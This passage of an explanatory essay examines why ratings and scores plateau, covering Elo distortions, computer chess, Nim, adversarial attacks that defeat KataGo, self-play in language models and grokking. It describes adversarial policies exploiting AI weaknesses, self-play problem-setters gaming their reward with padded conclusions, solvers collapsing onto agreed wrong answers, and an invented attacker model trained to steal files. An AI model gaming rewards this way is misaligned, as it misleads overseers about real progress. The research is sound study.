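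Adding copies of an agent to the pool can distort ratings even when there is no cycle. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, give an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. If each pair plays equally often, the best-fitting Elo ratings predict that A will beat C in 78% of games, already below the true 90%. With ten copies of B, the prediction falls to 63%. Most of A's and C's games are now close contests against copies of B, so the fit moves their ratings closer together to match those games, and the one-sided match between A and C has little effect on it.

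Pool-based ratings can make a plateau hard to interpret. A training run that saves a version of the system at regular intervals fills the pool of opponents with near-copies whenever progress slows. If the system then learns something that helps mainly against a different kind of opponent, its many close games against recent versions of itself will make the improvement look small.

### Draws in computer chess

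The best chess engines draw nearly all their games against one another if the openings are fair to both sides. An engine that wins 4% of its games and draws the rest scores 52%, which is a lead of only 14 Elo points. If 99% of games are draws, an engine that wins the remaining 1% leads by less than 4 points.

Larry Kaufman, a developer of the Komodo engine, reported in the forum thread *Testing depend largely on good Openings* (2022) that the top five engines on one rating list were within four points of each other. He thought that ratings on that list were rising by about two points a year and that the rise would slow further. In *Mystery engine at CCC* (2023), he counted draws in about 96% of the games between a version of Komodo and the seven highest-rated opposing engines.

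Many testers have therefore switched to unbalanced openings, which give one side an advantage. The engines play each opening twice, swapping sides, so that neither benefits overall. A slightly stronger engine may win from the better side and draw from the worse one, scoring 1.5 points out of 2. Kaufman expected that a rating gap of four points with balanced openings might become 40 or more. But if the side with the advantage never loses, neither engine can score more than 75% over the pair of games, which limits the rating lead to about 190 points.

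The differences between engines reappeared when games started from unbalanced openings. In *UHO openings contain many too imbalanced positions*, a user called PavelChess played two copies of the Stockfish engine against each other, letting one examine twice as many positions per move. Over 1,000 games, the copy with more search won 416, lost 122 and drew 462, a lead of about 105 rating points. PavelChess also estimated that about a quarter of the openings were too lopsided for the extra search to matter. In those openings, whichever engine had the better side won, so each pair of games ended 1–1, the same score as two draws.

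The choice of openings can affect the rating gap as much as the engines do. In one set of tests that the 2022 thread discusses, Stockfish 15 beat Komodo Dragon 3 by 13 wins to none with 137 draws, a lead of 30 points. On another list, all 68 games between them were draws. Kaufman's best guess was that the first set included some openings that strongly favoured White, although the engines also had different amounts of time and computing power in the two sets.

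Some people in the forum objected that an engine which is 100 points better only from strange positions is not really 100 points better at chess. That is a reasonable complaint about predicting who would win a normal match, but the unbalanced games are more informative about whether engines are still improving. The flat ratings probably reflect a ceiling of the task, since a good enough player can nearly always draw from a fair opening. Kaufman had no doubt that top engines miss many winning moves, but he questioned whether they would ever reach the positions where this happens from sound openings.

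### A rising rating without mastery

We need a game whose correct moves are known to test whether a rating reflects mastery. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, used Nim. Two players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. To play perfectly, a player writes the heap sizes in binary and adds them without carrying. If the result, called the nim-sum, is zero, the player to move will lose against perfect play. Otherwise, the player can win by making a move that brings the nim-sum to zero. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the first four have a nim-sum of zero, so the winning move is to take the whole heap of 9.

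Zhou and Riis trained AlphaZero-style programs on boards with five, six and seven heaps. After each round of training, they rated the newest version against all the earlier versions they had stored. The rating rose rapidly with five heaps and more slowly with six. With seven, it largely stopped rising after about 420 rounds.

The seven-heap program had learned very little about correct play by then. The move its policy network ranked highest was barely more likely to be correct than a random one. In the opening position, the program failed to identify any of the three winning moves even after more than four million simulations. Its rating had risen because it could beat earlier versions of itself, which does not require finding the correct moves.

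The study also reports how often the value network could tell a winning position from a losing one. Accuracy reached 90% with five heaps and exceeded 60% with six, but stayed near 50% with seven, which the study describes as similar to random guessing. The 90% result is no evidence that the five-heap program had mastered the game, because most Nim positions are wins for the player to move. With five heaps, the player to move is losing (the nim-sum is zero) in only 384 of the 3,840 possible positions, so a network that always answered "win" would also be 90% accurate. With six or seven heaps, it would be right more than 92% of the time on evenly sampled positions.

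The results for choosing moves are better evidence. On five heaps, a lookup table trained the same way as the policy network was right about 80% of the time, and the network was right about half as often. In the opening position, the network gave the winning move a probability of 98%. But with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, it gave 97% to a losing move, and four million simulations did not correct the mistake.

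Zhou and Riis distinguish a champion, who gets the best possible result from the standard starting position, from an expert, who finds the best move in any position. Games from the standard start mostly test whether a system is a champion. Finding out what it can do in unfamiliar situations also requires testing whether it is an expert.

### Opponents from outside the pool

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* is the best-known demonstration that a rating can miss a serious weakness. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary through repeated games against a frozen copy of KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary learned only from its own moves, but while planning it could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

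The adversary was trained with less than 14% as much compute as KataGo, yet it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at settings well beyond human strength. It won by tricking KataGo into letting it capture a large ring-shaped group of stones. Even when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, the adversary won 72% of the time. Human experts learned to beat several top programs with the same trick.

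However, amateurs could beat the adversary in ordinary play. Its 97% win rate against KataGo corresponds to a lead of about 600 Elo points, so a rating based only on those games would put it far above the best humans. This is a very large cycle at a level of play where the spinning-top results would lead us to expect few cycles.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attack to the program's training, and the improved program stopped losing to the original adversary. But in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained that adversary further and raised its win rate from 0% to 92%, with 8% of the compute used for the defence. They also found a new attack that did not involve a ring of stones.

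They then ran nine rounds of attack and defence. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary until its win rate stopped rising, usually above 95%, and then trained the adversary to attack again. The final version of KataGo beat all eight earlier adversaries. Yet a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of KataGo's training compute, beat it in 81% of games, although the attack worked less well when KataGo searched more deeply. The plateau in KataGo's win rate showed that it had learned to handle the known attacks, but gave very little evidence about how it would handle new ones.

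A developer could make the same mistake with the invented run. The model's 12% comes from attacks on one defending program. A different defence might have a weakness that the model could exploit far more often, even if that defence does better than the current one against every other attacker in the pool.

### Anchors and other remedies

A simple way to prevent drift is to freeze some old opponents and test every new version against them. Morandin and colleagues chose 15 networks of different strengths and had every new network play 100 games against each. They combined the 15 results into a single score, but the separate results also show where a network is strong or weak.

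Anchors eventually become too easy. A player who is 800 points ahead of an anchor should score 99.0%, and one who is 900 points ahead should score 99.4%. Over 400 games, that 100-point improvement should add fewer than two wins. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) describes the same problem in training, where a much weaker opponent provides almost no learning signal. Developers therefore have to add stronger anchors over time and measure them against the old ones. If each of ten such comparisons has an independent error of 20 points, the total error is about 63 points.

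Perfect play is a better reference because no player can surpass it. The nim-sum provides one for Nim, and Jones fixed the rating of perfect play at zero for small Hex boards. There is no such reference for full-size Go.

Developers can also publish the result of every pairing instead of only a rating. A full table reveals cycles and near-copies, but 100 saved versions make 4,950 pairings, which at 400 games each would take nearly two million games. Even a full table covers only the players in it. Balduzzi and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that someone who has seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper is simply better.

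Several alternatives to Elo make better use of such a table. Balduzzi and colleagues (2018) proposed multidimensional Elo, which in its simplest form gives each player two extra numbers, *a* and *b*, and adds *a*₁*b*₂ − *b*₁*a*₂ to the difference in ratings. This extra term can represent a cycle, and with it the formula picks the right favourite every time for the three Go programs, although a formula with more numbers to adjust will fit past results more closely anyway. *α-Rank* (2019) also handles cycles, by ranking players according to how a population of them would evolve.

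Copies need a different solution, and the 2018 paper's other proposal, Nash averaging, weights opponents so that adding a duplicate changes nothing. Lanctot and colleagues object that it can ignore much of the data and that adding or removing a player may change its results a lot. They prefer maximal lotteries, a voting method that is also unaffected by copies.

*On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) shows that Elo can misrank players even when there are no cycles or copies. Suppose player A beats each of players B and C 55% of the time, and B beats C 95% of the time. Elo ranks B highest because B wins more games overall, even though B loses to A more often than not. The paper's alternative gives each player two numbers instead of one.

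None of these methods can account for an opponent that nobody has trained. The only way to look for weaknesses that such an opponent could exploit is to train new opponents against the system, as Wang and colleagues did. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that there is none. In Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds, three of the adversaries did poorly against the versions of KataGo they were trained to beat. The last adversary beat those versions, so the three earlier ones had probably got stuck during training.

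### Leaderboards for chatbots

Some public leaderboards rate chatbots in a similar way. Two models answer the same prompt, a person votes for the better answer, and the votes produce Elo-style ratings. Here too, only differences between ratings have meaning, and a company that releases many similar versions of one model can shift the ratings of others. If all the leading models can answer most prompts well, many votes will be ties or close to random, and the ratings will bunch together as they do in chess. Harder prompts may separate the models again.

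Older models can serve as anchors if they stay on the leaderboard unchanged, but voters and their prompts may change. Votes measure which answer people prefer, and few voters would ask for malicious software or be able to tell whether it works. A model could therefore become much better at writing such software without any change in its rating.

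## Why self-play stops improving

A system's rating can stay flat while the system is still improving, but sometimes it has stopped improving. In that case, the argument for testing less often depends on the assumption that more of the same training would achieve nothing. This is hard to judge in self-play because the system generates its own training data.

In game self-play, a system plays against copies or earlier versions of itself, so the games are neither hopeless nor trivial. With language models, one copy sets problems, another tries to solve them, and both learn from the results. Learning could in principle go on indefinitely if the opponents or problems kept getting harder at the right pace, but in practice it usually stalls, often quite early.

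### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), two teams played hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. The hiders had some time to prepare before the seekers could move. The hiders earned 1 point whenever all of them were out of sight and lost 1 otherwise, and the seekers earned the opposite. Neither team earned points for using the objects.

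At first the teams learned only to run and chase. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build shelters by pushing boxes together and locking them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to get in. Only 10 million games later, the hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there.

The researchers expected progress to end at that point. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to climb a locked ramp onto a box, grab the box beneath them and ride it to the shelter. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building.

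This "box surfing" appeared after a gap of about 270 million games, more than twice as long as all the training before the gap. Someone who stopped the run at 300 million games would have seen no new strategy for the last 190 million, and could easily have concluded that the teams had none left to find.

The reward was a poor guide to these changes because, like a rating, it stays flat when both sides improve equally. OpenAI, where most of the researchers worked, acknowledged that it can be unclear from the reward whether the agents are improving evenly or have stagnated. The hiders' reward even kept falling after they had learned to lock all the boxes, probably because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time. The researchers identified the strategies by watching games and counting how often the agents moved and locked objects. A new strategy could be hard to see even in these counts,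 since box surfing increased box movement only slightly.

Some versions of the experiment stalled much earlier. Runs that used much less experience per update had not learned to defend against ramps by the end of their allotted games, and runs with less varied arenas went through fewer strategies. In both cases, more strategies were possible in the game, so the training setup caused these stalls.

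### Opponents that are too alike

A system that plays mainly against the newest versions of itself may learn to beat one narrow style. *ShuttleArena* (Ding, 2026) tested a remedy in simulated badminton, where an agent chooses each shot and where to move afterwards.

For the first 3 million training steps, the agent mostly played recent versions of itself. Ding then split the training into two branches. One continued as before, and the other played a broader mix of opponents, with 70% drawn from across the agent's history and 10% following simple hand-written rules. Ding rated saved versions from both branches against the same fixed opponents.

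The first branch levelled off at around 3 million steps, while the second kept improving until about 5 or 6 million. Since the same network improved further when its opponents changed, the plateau at 3 million was not the limit of the game or the network.

The result is an average over five random starts, and individual runs varied considerably. Some of the gain may come from the choice of test, because an agent trained against many styles should do better against a pool of many styles. The second branch also levelled off. Ding did not try an even broader mixture or a larger network after that, so we don't know what caused the later plateau.

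### Problems that are hard but useless

When a language model sets its own problems, it needs a reward for setting good ones. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes a common reward, in which the problem-setter earns 1 − *s* if the solver succeeds on a fraction *s* of its attempts, and nothing if *s* is 0 or 1. For example, a problem solved in two of eight attempts earns 0.75. This rewards problems that the solver can only just solve, but a problem can be difficult without teaching the solver anything.

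*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* demonstrates this in mathematics. Its method, Self-Guided Self-Play, uses 3,323 theorems written in Lean, a language that lets a program check proofs. The problem-setter, the solver and a judge all start as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model.

1. For every theorem that the solver has never proved, the problem-setter writes a related, easier one.
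2. The solver makes eight attempts at each original theorem and each new one, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. The solver learns from its correct proofs, but only on problems that it solves at most half the time.
4. The problem-setter earns the difficulty reward multiplied by a score from the judge. It gets no difficulty reward for the easiest 30% of problems.

The judge gives a new problem a higher score if it is relevant to the unsolved theorem, has no unnecessary assumptions and has a simple conclusion. A problem with a very complicated conclusion scores zero. The judge doesn't learn during the run. The researchers wrote its instructions after a long trial run in which they looked for flaws in the generated problems, so the guidance doesn't come entirely from the model.

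Without the judge, the problem-setter eventually began writing long conclusions made of many alternatives joined by "or". More than 80% of its problems eventually took this form, compared with fewer than 10% of the original theorems, and the conclusions grew to nearly ten times the original length. The solver could learn from more of these problems than before, but they did not help it prove more of the original theorems.

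The full method took fewer than 80 rounds to pass the fitted asymptote of the best ordinary reinforcement-learning run, and its own fitted asymptote was 7 points higher. That gap is much larger than the fit's 1.1% uncertainty, which does not include differences between training runs.

After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model had also proved more of the theorems than a 671-billion-parameter version did in four attempts at each. This comparison favors the small model, which by then had made about 1,600 attempts at each theorem. But extra attempts alone don't explain its success, because sampling proofs without any training did worse.

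The judge accounts for only part of the improvement:

| Version | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Full method | Asymptote of 67.1% |
| No judge | Asymptote of 65.5% |
| Problem-setter never updated | Worse than no judge, better than ordinary reinforcement learning |
| No judge, and problem-setter not shown unsolved theorems | No better than ordinary reinforcement learning |

Most of the 7 points therefore came from aiming the new problems at particular unsolved theorems. The judge added 1.6 points, but leaving the last 30% of the full run out of the fit lowered the estimated asymptote by about as much, so the judge's effect on the asymptote is uncertain. The judge probably did help, since the version with it was ahead throughout training.

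The version with a fixed problem-setter stalled for a different reason. The solver soon learned to solve the kinds of problems the problem-setter wrote, so it had fewer and fewer left to learn from.

A stall can also begin in the solver. With another popular training algorithm, CISPO, the solver's attempts at each problem became nearly identical, so it either solved a problem every time or never. Neither outcome gives the problem-setter any reward, so the problem-setter stopped learning too. The solver's lack of variety caused what looks, from the problem-setter's side, like a shortage of good problems. The asymptote was essentially the same as for CISPO without invented problems.

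### Collapse without a filter

*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when faulty problems get into training. In the main experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote short Python programs and then predicted their output. A filter ran each program twice and allowed it into training only if it worked and gave the same output both times.

The researchers also varied the solver's reward. In some runs, the solver was rewarded for matching the program's real output. In others, it gave 16 answers, and each answer's reward was the share of the 16 that agreed with it, whether or not it was correct. The researchers repeated the experiment in a tiny invented language for arithmetic, in which a program's output cannot be ambiguous.

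| Filter | Solver's reward | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, invented language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | None | 14% | 53% |
| On | Real output | 71% | 61% |
| On | Agreement | 67% | 60–63% |
| Off | Real output | 0.2–0.6% | 50–58% |
| Off | Agreement | 0.2–0.7% | 18–38% |

With the agreement reward, the easiest way to score well is to give the same answer 16 times. Every answer then earns the maximum, and learning stops just as it does when every attempt fails. Without the filter, the Python runs reached this state within about 200 steps. A graph of their reward would plateau at the maximum even though the model got almost every real question wrong.

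The Python runs that rewarded the real output failed because many programs had no single correct output; some printed items in an order that changed from run to run. In the invented language, which avoids this problem, the same reward without a filter kept accuracy near its starting level. The small gains with the filter are less certain because they were measured on 150 test questions.

Pu and colleagues then let a fraction of the faulty Python programs through, using the agreement reward. At 5%, the solver's reward on its training problems drifted far from its real accuracy, but test accuracy barely changed. At 40%, accuracy on predicting outputs fell to 0.4%. Someone who followed only the average over a mixture of coding tests would have reported a plateau, because that average was 33%, close to its starting value of 31%.

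The model stopped improving even with a strict filter. In the run with the best result, it learned quickly for about 160 steps while new problems arrived, then more slowly for another 280 as it trained on old ones, and then stagnated. Late in a similar run, fewer than 1% of the proposed problems were entering the training pool. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding outside problems, but did not test this.

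### Whether a closed loop can add information

Some researchers think self-play has to stall because a model that learns only from its own output has no source of new knowledge. They argue that no filter or judge inside the loop could fix this.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, put this into mathematics. Let *X* be the ability that the model is trying to acquire, *P*ₜ the model's parameters at round *t*, and *Q*ₜ the data it generates. The mutual information *I*(*P*ₜ; *X*) measures how much knowing the parameters reduces uncertainty about *X*. The next parameters depend only on *P*ₜ, *Q*ₜ and random noise, and *Q*ₜ itself depends only on *P*ₜ and noise. A standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, states that processing a variable cannot increase its information about something else. It follows that

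*I*(*P*ₜ₊₁; *X*) ≤ *I*(*P*ₜ; *X*)

The proof assumes that no step of the loop uses any outside signal about *X*. Fresh human data, a program that checks answers, or an experiment would break this assumption.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, argue on similar grounds that there is no reason for a model to improve if it is trained only to reproduce its own outputs. They accept that the same loop can improve the model if independent checking is added. Surprisingly little outside data may also be enough. In their simplest mathematical model, if outside data make up half of the first round, a third of the second, a quarter of the third and so on, the share falls to 1% by round 99, but only 1% of the trained model's initial error is left.

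A player can also have information without being able to use it. Jones's programs went from random to perfect play in Hex through self-play, even though the rules already determine the best move in every position. In the theorem's sense, a player who knows the rules has nothing more to learn about perfect play. One could count the rules as an outside signal, but then the theorem doesn't apply to games at all.

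*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) develops this reply. A learner with limited computing power can gain from working out what its existing knowledge implies, especially when setting a problem is easier than solving it. For instance, it is easy to multiply two large primes but hard to recover them from the product. Liu and colleagues still expect a loop to stall if its problems stop containing patterns the learner can pick up.

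The theorem explains little of what happened in the experiments. Lean provides outside information, so the theorem does not imply that ordinary reinforcement learning on the 3,323 problems had to level off where it did. Self-Guided Self-Play went 7 points further with the same problems and the same checker, so a lack of outside information cannot have caused the lower plateau.

Pu and colleagues' runs with the agreement reward come closer to a closed loop. The solver got no feedback on whether its answers were right, and the filter checked only whether a program ran reliably, but accuracy on Python still rose from 14% to 67%. The model probably had much of this ability already and learned to use it more consistently. A score can therefore rise a lot while the information available to the system stays fixed.

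The theorem allows a closed loop to get worse but doesn't predict when it will. Wang and colleagues ran six self-training methods for 15 rounds, and in each one accuracy rose, levelled off and then fell. In the run they examined most closely, the share of held-out mathematics problems solved in one attempt peaked at 43% in round 4 and dropped to 29% by round 15. The share solved at least once in eight attempts (pass@8) fell from 75% to 56%, so the model had stopped finding some solutions, as well as finding others less often. But the theorem can't explain this decline, because the run checked the model's answers against the correct ones, which is an outside signal.

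Wang and colleagues' measure of novelty is more useful in practice. After each round, they fitted a small language model to that round's questions and answers, then measured how much worse the model predicted those of the next round. A difference near zero meant the loop was mostly repeating itself. For all six methods, the measure fell below a tenth of its initial value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked.

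When they added questions from outside after this point, their method's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose by another 2.1 points. They took only the questions, so the model still had to produce and check its own answers. This suggests that the loop had run short of useful questions while the model could still learn.

A loop can also be so closed that its own measurements don't reveal a problem. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) reports a case in which a model judged conversations by standards it had inferred itself. Its criticisms seemed reasonable in every round, but quality collapsed over time without any sign of this inside the loop.

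Some methods called self-play depend almost entirely on outside data. In SPIN, a language model learns to prefer a fixed set of expert answers to the answers of its previous version. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this amounts to imitating the experts. Once the model's answers match theirs, there is no difference left to learn from, so more rounds will not take the model beyond the expert data.

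### Telling a poor supply from a limited learner

The most direct test is to keep the learner and change what it practises on. If learning restarts, as it did in the badminton study, the opponents or problems were the limit. If it doesn't, the next test is to train a larger network, or use a different training algorithm, on the same material. If the new learner keeps improving, the original learner was the limit.

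Records from the stalled run can suggest which test to try first.

| Observation | More likely cause |
| --- | --- |
| The problem-setter's reward rises, but scores on fixed outside problems do not | Poor problems |
| New problems closely resemble those of the previous round | Poor problems |
| The learner beats recent opponents but loses to older or unfamiliar ones | Narrow opponents |
| Varied problems of middling difficulty are plentiful, but practice on them does not help | Limited learner |
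| Repeated attempts at the same problem become nearly identical | Training algorithm |

None of these signs is conclusive. For example, if the solver solves almost every problem either every time or never, the problem-setter may be writing bad problems, or the solver's answers may have lost their variety, as they did under CISPO. Testing the solver on problems from another source that the starting model solved about half the time would help distinguish these causes. If the solver now solves each of those problems either every time or never, the cause is probably its loss of variety.

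How good a problem is for training also depends on the model learning from it. Liu and colleagues estimated how much learnable structure models of different sizes could find in the same generated coding problems. The estimate rose with model size and then fell, perhaps because the largest models memorised the problems instead. The measure is new and the experiments were small, but the results are a reason to vary the model and the supply of problems separately.

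Suppose the developer in the invented run does retrain the defending program every week. The simulator checks whether the model really stole the file, so the loop has an outside signal and the closed-loop theorem is no reason to expect a ceiling at 12%. The developer could make two copies of the attacker, train one against the newest defender and the other against a mixture of old defenders and some written by other people, and test both on networks that neither has seen. If the second copy does better, the opponents were at least partly responsible for the original plateau. If both stay flat, the developer could train a larger attacker against the same mixture. If all three are still flat after a few weeks, that would be weaker evidence than an improvement, since the hide-and-seek teams found their next strategy only after a far longer wait than any before it.

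## Grokking and progress hidden under a flat curve

In hide-and-seek, each team kept changing the problem that the other had to solve. In grokking, a network that has memorised its training data suddenly learns to generalise after a long plateau, even though the task, the data and the training method stay the same. Researchers who looked inside networks that grokked found steady progress while the score was flat. A developer who could measure such progress during a run might be able to tell a plateau that is about to end from one that will last.

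### The original experiment

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on division modulo 97. In this arithmetic, numbers wrap round to 0 after 96. For example, 3 divided by 2 is 50, because 2 × 50 is 100, which wraps round to 3. The researchers trained the network on a random half of the 9,312 possible equations and tested it on the other half. They represented each number by an arbitrary symbol, so the symbols didn't show that 5 comes between 4 and 6.

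Within 1,000 training steps, the network got almost every training equation right. Its accuracy on the test equations was little better than chance (about 1%) until around step 100,000, and approached 100% only near step 1,000,000. The test loss got worse for most of the plateau, so many developers would have diagnosed overfitting and stopped the run.

The delay depended on the amount of data. In another task, the network had to combine rearrangements of five objects. When it trained on 25–30% of the possible equations, each percentage point of data removed lengthened the typical time to 99% test accuracy by 40–50%, so going from 30% to 25% would make the wait five to eight times as long. With much more data, training and test accuracy rose more or less together. But for one operation, *x*³ + *xy*² + *y*, the network did not generalise within the 100,000 steps allowed, even when it trained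 on 95% of the equations.

Other details of the setup matter just as much. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic, by changing the size of the network's initial weights. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) finds that the range of model sizes that grok consistently narrows as the modulus grows. With moduli of 193, 197 and 199, no model size in the study showed a delay in all ten of its runs.

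### Why the general solution comes late

The usual explanation depends on weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each update. It goes like this.

1. The network memorises quickly, because every training example it stores lowers the training loss straight away.
2. A general rule grows more slowly alongside the memorised answers. It has several parts, which are of little use until they work together.
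3. Once the network has memorised everything, its training loss is close to zero. Its errors then hardly change the weights, but weight decay keeps shrinking them.
4. The rule needs less total weight than a long list of memorised answers, so weight decay gradually favours the rule.
5. When the memorised answers have become weak enough, the rule determines the output on new examples too, and the test score jumps.

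This also explains why the amount of data matters. Suppose that memorising takes one unit of weight per example and the rule takes 2,000 units however many examples there are. With 4,000 examples the rule takes less weight, but with 1,000 memorising does. Vikrant Varma and colleagues used this account to predict that a network that had already grokked would go back to memorising if they continued training it on a much smaller dataset. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that it did. They also predicted and found networks that generalised late but only partly.

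Weight decay cannot fully explain grokking, because Power and colleagues' famous division run grokked without it. They had turned it off to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a simple mathematical model that also groks without weight decay. The delay in that model depends on the initial weights, the strength of the pattern in the data and the number of examples relative to the size of the problem. Several mechanisms can probably produce the same curve, so we cannot tell from its shape which one is at work.

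### A network taken apart

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out how one grokking network did addition modulo 113. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It memorised those pairs quickly and generalised to the rest after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

The network had learned to add by rotating around a circle. Picture a clock face with 113 positions. To add *a* and *b*, the network turns the hand by an angle proportional to *a*, then by an angle proportional to *b*. In symbols, it takes a frequency *w* = 2π*k*/113, represents each number by its sine and cosine, and combines them with the trigonometric identities taught in school to get the sine and cosine of *w*(*a* + *b*). It then scores each possible answer *c* by

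cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct. With only one frequency, the nearest wrong answer would score 0.998, which is too close for comfort. The network therefore adds up the scores for five frequencies (*k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and these all peak together only at the correct answer.

To check this, Nanda and colleagues deleted parts of the network's output. Deleting any of the five frequencies made its predictions much worse, while deleting everything else lowered its loss by 70%.

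Nanda and colleagues then used the same deletions to build two progress measures, which they calculated for earlier stages of the run. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five frequencies remain, so it falls as the network learns the rule. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when the five frequencies are removed. It rises as the network starts to use the rule for answers it used to recall from memory.

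| Epochs | Test score | Inside the network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–1,400 | Flat | The network memorises and does not use the five frequencies |
| 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Restricted loss starts to fall, excluded loss rises, and the weights shrink |
| 9,400–14,000 | Jumps to nearly 100% | Weight decay clears away the memorised answers |

The network had therefore built most of the rule before the jump, during 8,000 epochs in which the test score barely moved. The score jumped when the memorised answers stopped interfering with the rule.

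This would not have helped anyone watching the run at the time. Nanda and colleagues found the five frequencies by studying the finished network, so somebody at epoch 5,000 would not have known which ones to keep. They also say that they cannot predict when a jump will happen, and that their measures apply only to small networks doing this one task.

### Plateaus without memorisation

A network's loss can also plateau when it has no fixed training set to memorise. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) gave small transformers new random examples at every step. In the main task, the network must read 16 numbers, copy the first, and then give the sum, modulo 17, of each neighbouring pair. The loss stayed almost flat for roughly 150 steps and then fell sharply.

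During the plateau the network had a partial solution. It soon learned to copy the first number but failed on the rest. A network that gets the first of 16 outputs right and guesses the others would score about 12%, which happens to match the invented run. The real network also repeated itself. Within about 50 steps, roughly 80% of its outputs were the same as the output that followed, and its internal representations of different positions had become almost identical.

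Meanwhile, the network was learning which inputs to attend to. Each sum depends on just two of the input numbers, and the share of attention on those two rose gradually from close to zero. Much of this rise happened between steps 50 and 150, when the loss was hardly falling.

Gopalani and Hu then changed the attention directly. When they multiplied the attention on the correct positions by ten from the start, the network learned faster and its internal representations stayed more varied. When they multiplied it by 0.5 or 0.2, the plateau lasted much longer. They also froze the attention settings and input representations of a fully trained network and retrained the other layers from scratch, and the plateau almost disappeared. Freezing other trained parts instead did not remove it, so the main obstacle was the slow learning of attention.

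Anyone can count repeated outputs without knowing the solution, and the repetition began to decline before the loss dropped. This could make repetition a more practical warning sign, but it took a different form in other tasks. When the network had to produce running totals, it rarely gave the same output twice in a row and instead used only a few different numbers, which a counter of consecutive repeats would have missed.

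In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for intermediate steps of a calculation during the plateau. They trained 18,544 transformers on ten tasks, such as binary addition and searching a network of connected points, again without repeating examples. On six of the tasks, the best loss barely improved over a wide range of compute budgets and then dropped abruptly. The loss curves of single training runs had the same shape.

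Naidu and colleagues used probes, which are simple classifiers for reading one particular quantity from a network's internal activity. In addition problems, for example, they looked for the carry, the 1 that passes to the next column. The probes could read several such quantities, which they call quiet features, while the loss was still nearly flat. They then erased each feature from the network's activity and compared the damage with that from erasing something at random.

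| Task | What the researchers erased | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adding 16-bit numbers | Carry | −41 |
| Adding 64-bit numbers | Carry | −75 |
| Adding 16-bit numbers | Next digit of the first number | 0 |
| Adding 32-bit numbers | Next digit of the first number | −93 |
| Adding 64-bit numbers | Next digit of the first number | −6 |
| Searching a network | List of points to visit next | −44 |
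| Finding the run of numbers with the largest sum | Whether the previous number was negative | −4 |

The carry clearly mattered. But the next digit of the first number was vital for 32-bit addition and irrelevant for 16-bit addition, so a network may not need a feature even if it is readable. The experiment also shows only that networks use these features, not that the features determine when the jump happens.

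Naidu and colleagues think the loss stayed flat because a calculation missing some of its steps still gives wrong answers. All-or-nothing scoring has a similar floor effect, but here even the loss, which usually reflects small improvements, changed little.

A developer could easily watch the wrong feature. The probes could read some intermediate quantities only during or after the drop in loss, so tracking them would have given no warning. Many of the quiet features also became harder to read after the drop, perhaps because the network had switched to a different representation. On a monitoring chart, the network would seem to be losing the skill it had just gained.

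### Measures that do not need the answer

All these measures depended on knowing how to solve the task. A general warning sign would have to work for a skill that nobody has analysed.

The simplest possible early warning of the jump in test accuracy is a fall in the total size of the weights, which happens as weight decay removes memorised answers. But *ILDR* (2026) reports that this fall usually comes at or after the jump. Measures of the weight matrices' complexity also give little warning.

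The local learning coefficient has more theory behind it. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that deals with models in which many different weight settings produce the same behaviour. The coefficient, *λ*, is defined using the set of small changes to a network's weights that raise its loss by less than *ε*. As *ε* shrinks, the volume of this set shrinks roughly in proportion to *ε*^*λ*. If the loss curves upwards in 100 directions like a bowl, *λ* is 50. If 60 of those directions are completely flat instead, *λ* is 20. A low value means that much of the network could change without affecting what it does, so its solution is simple in this sense.

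The theory also gives a reason to expect jumps. With *n* training examples, an idealised learner prefers the solution that has the lowest value of

*F* = *nL* + *λ* ln *n*

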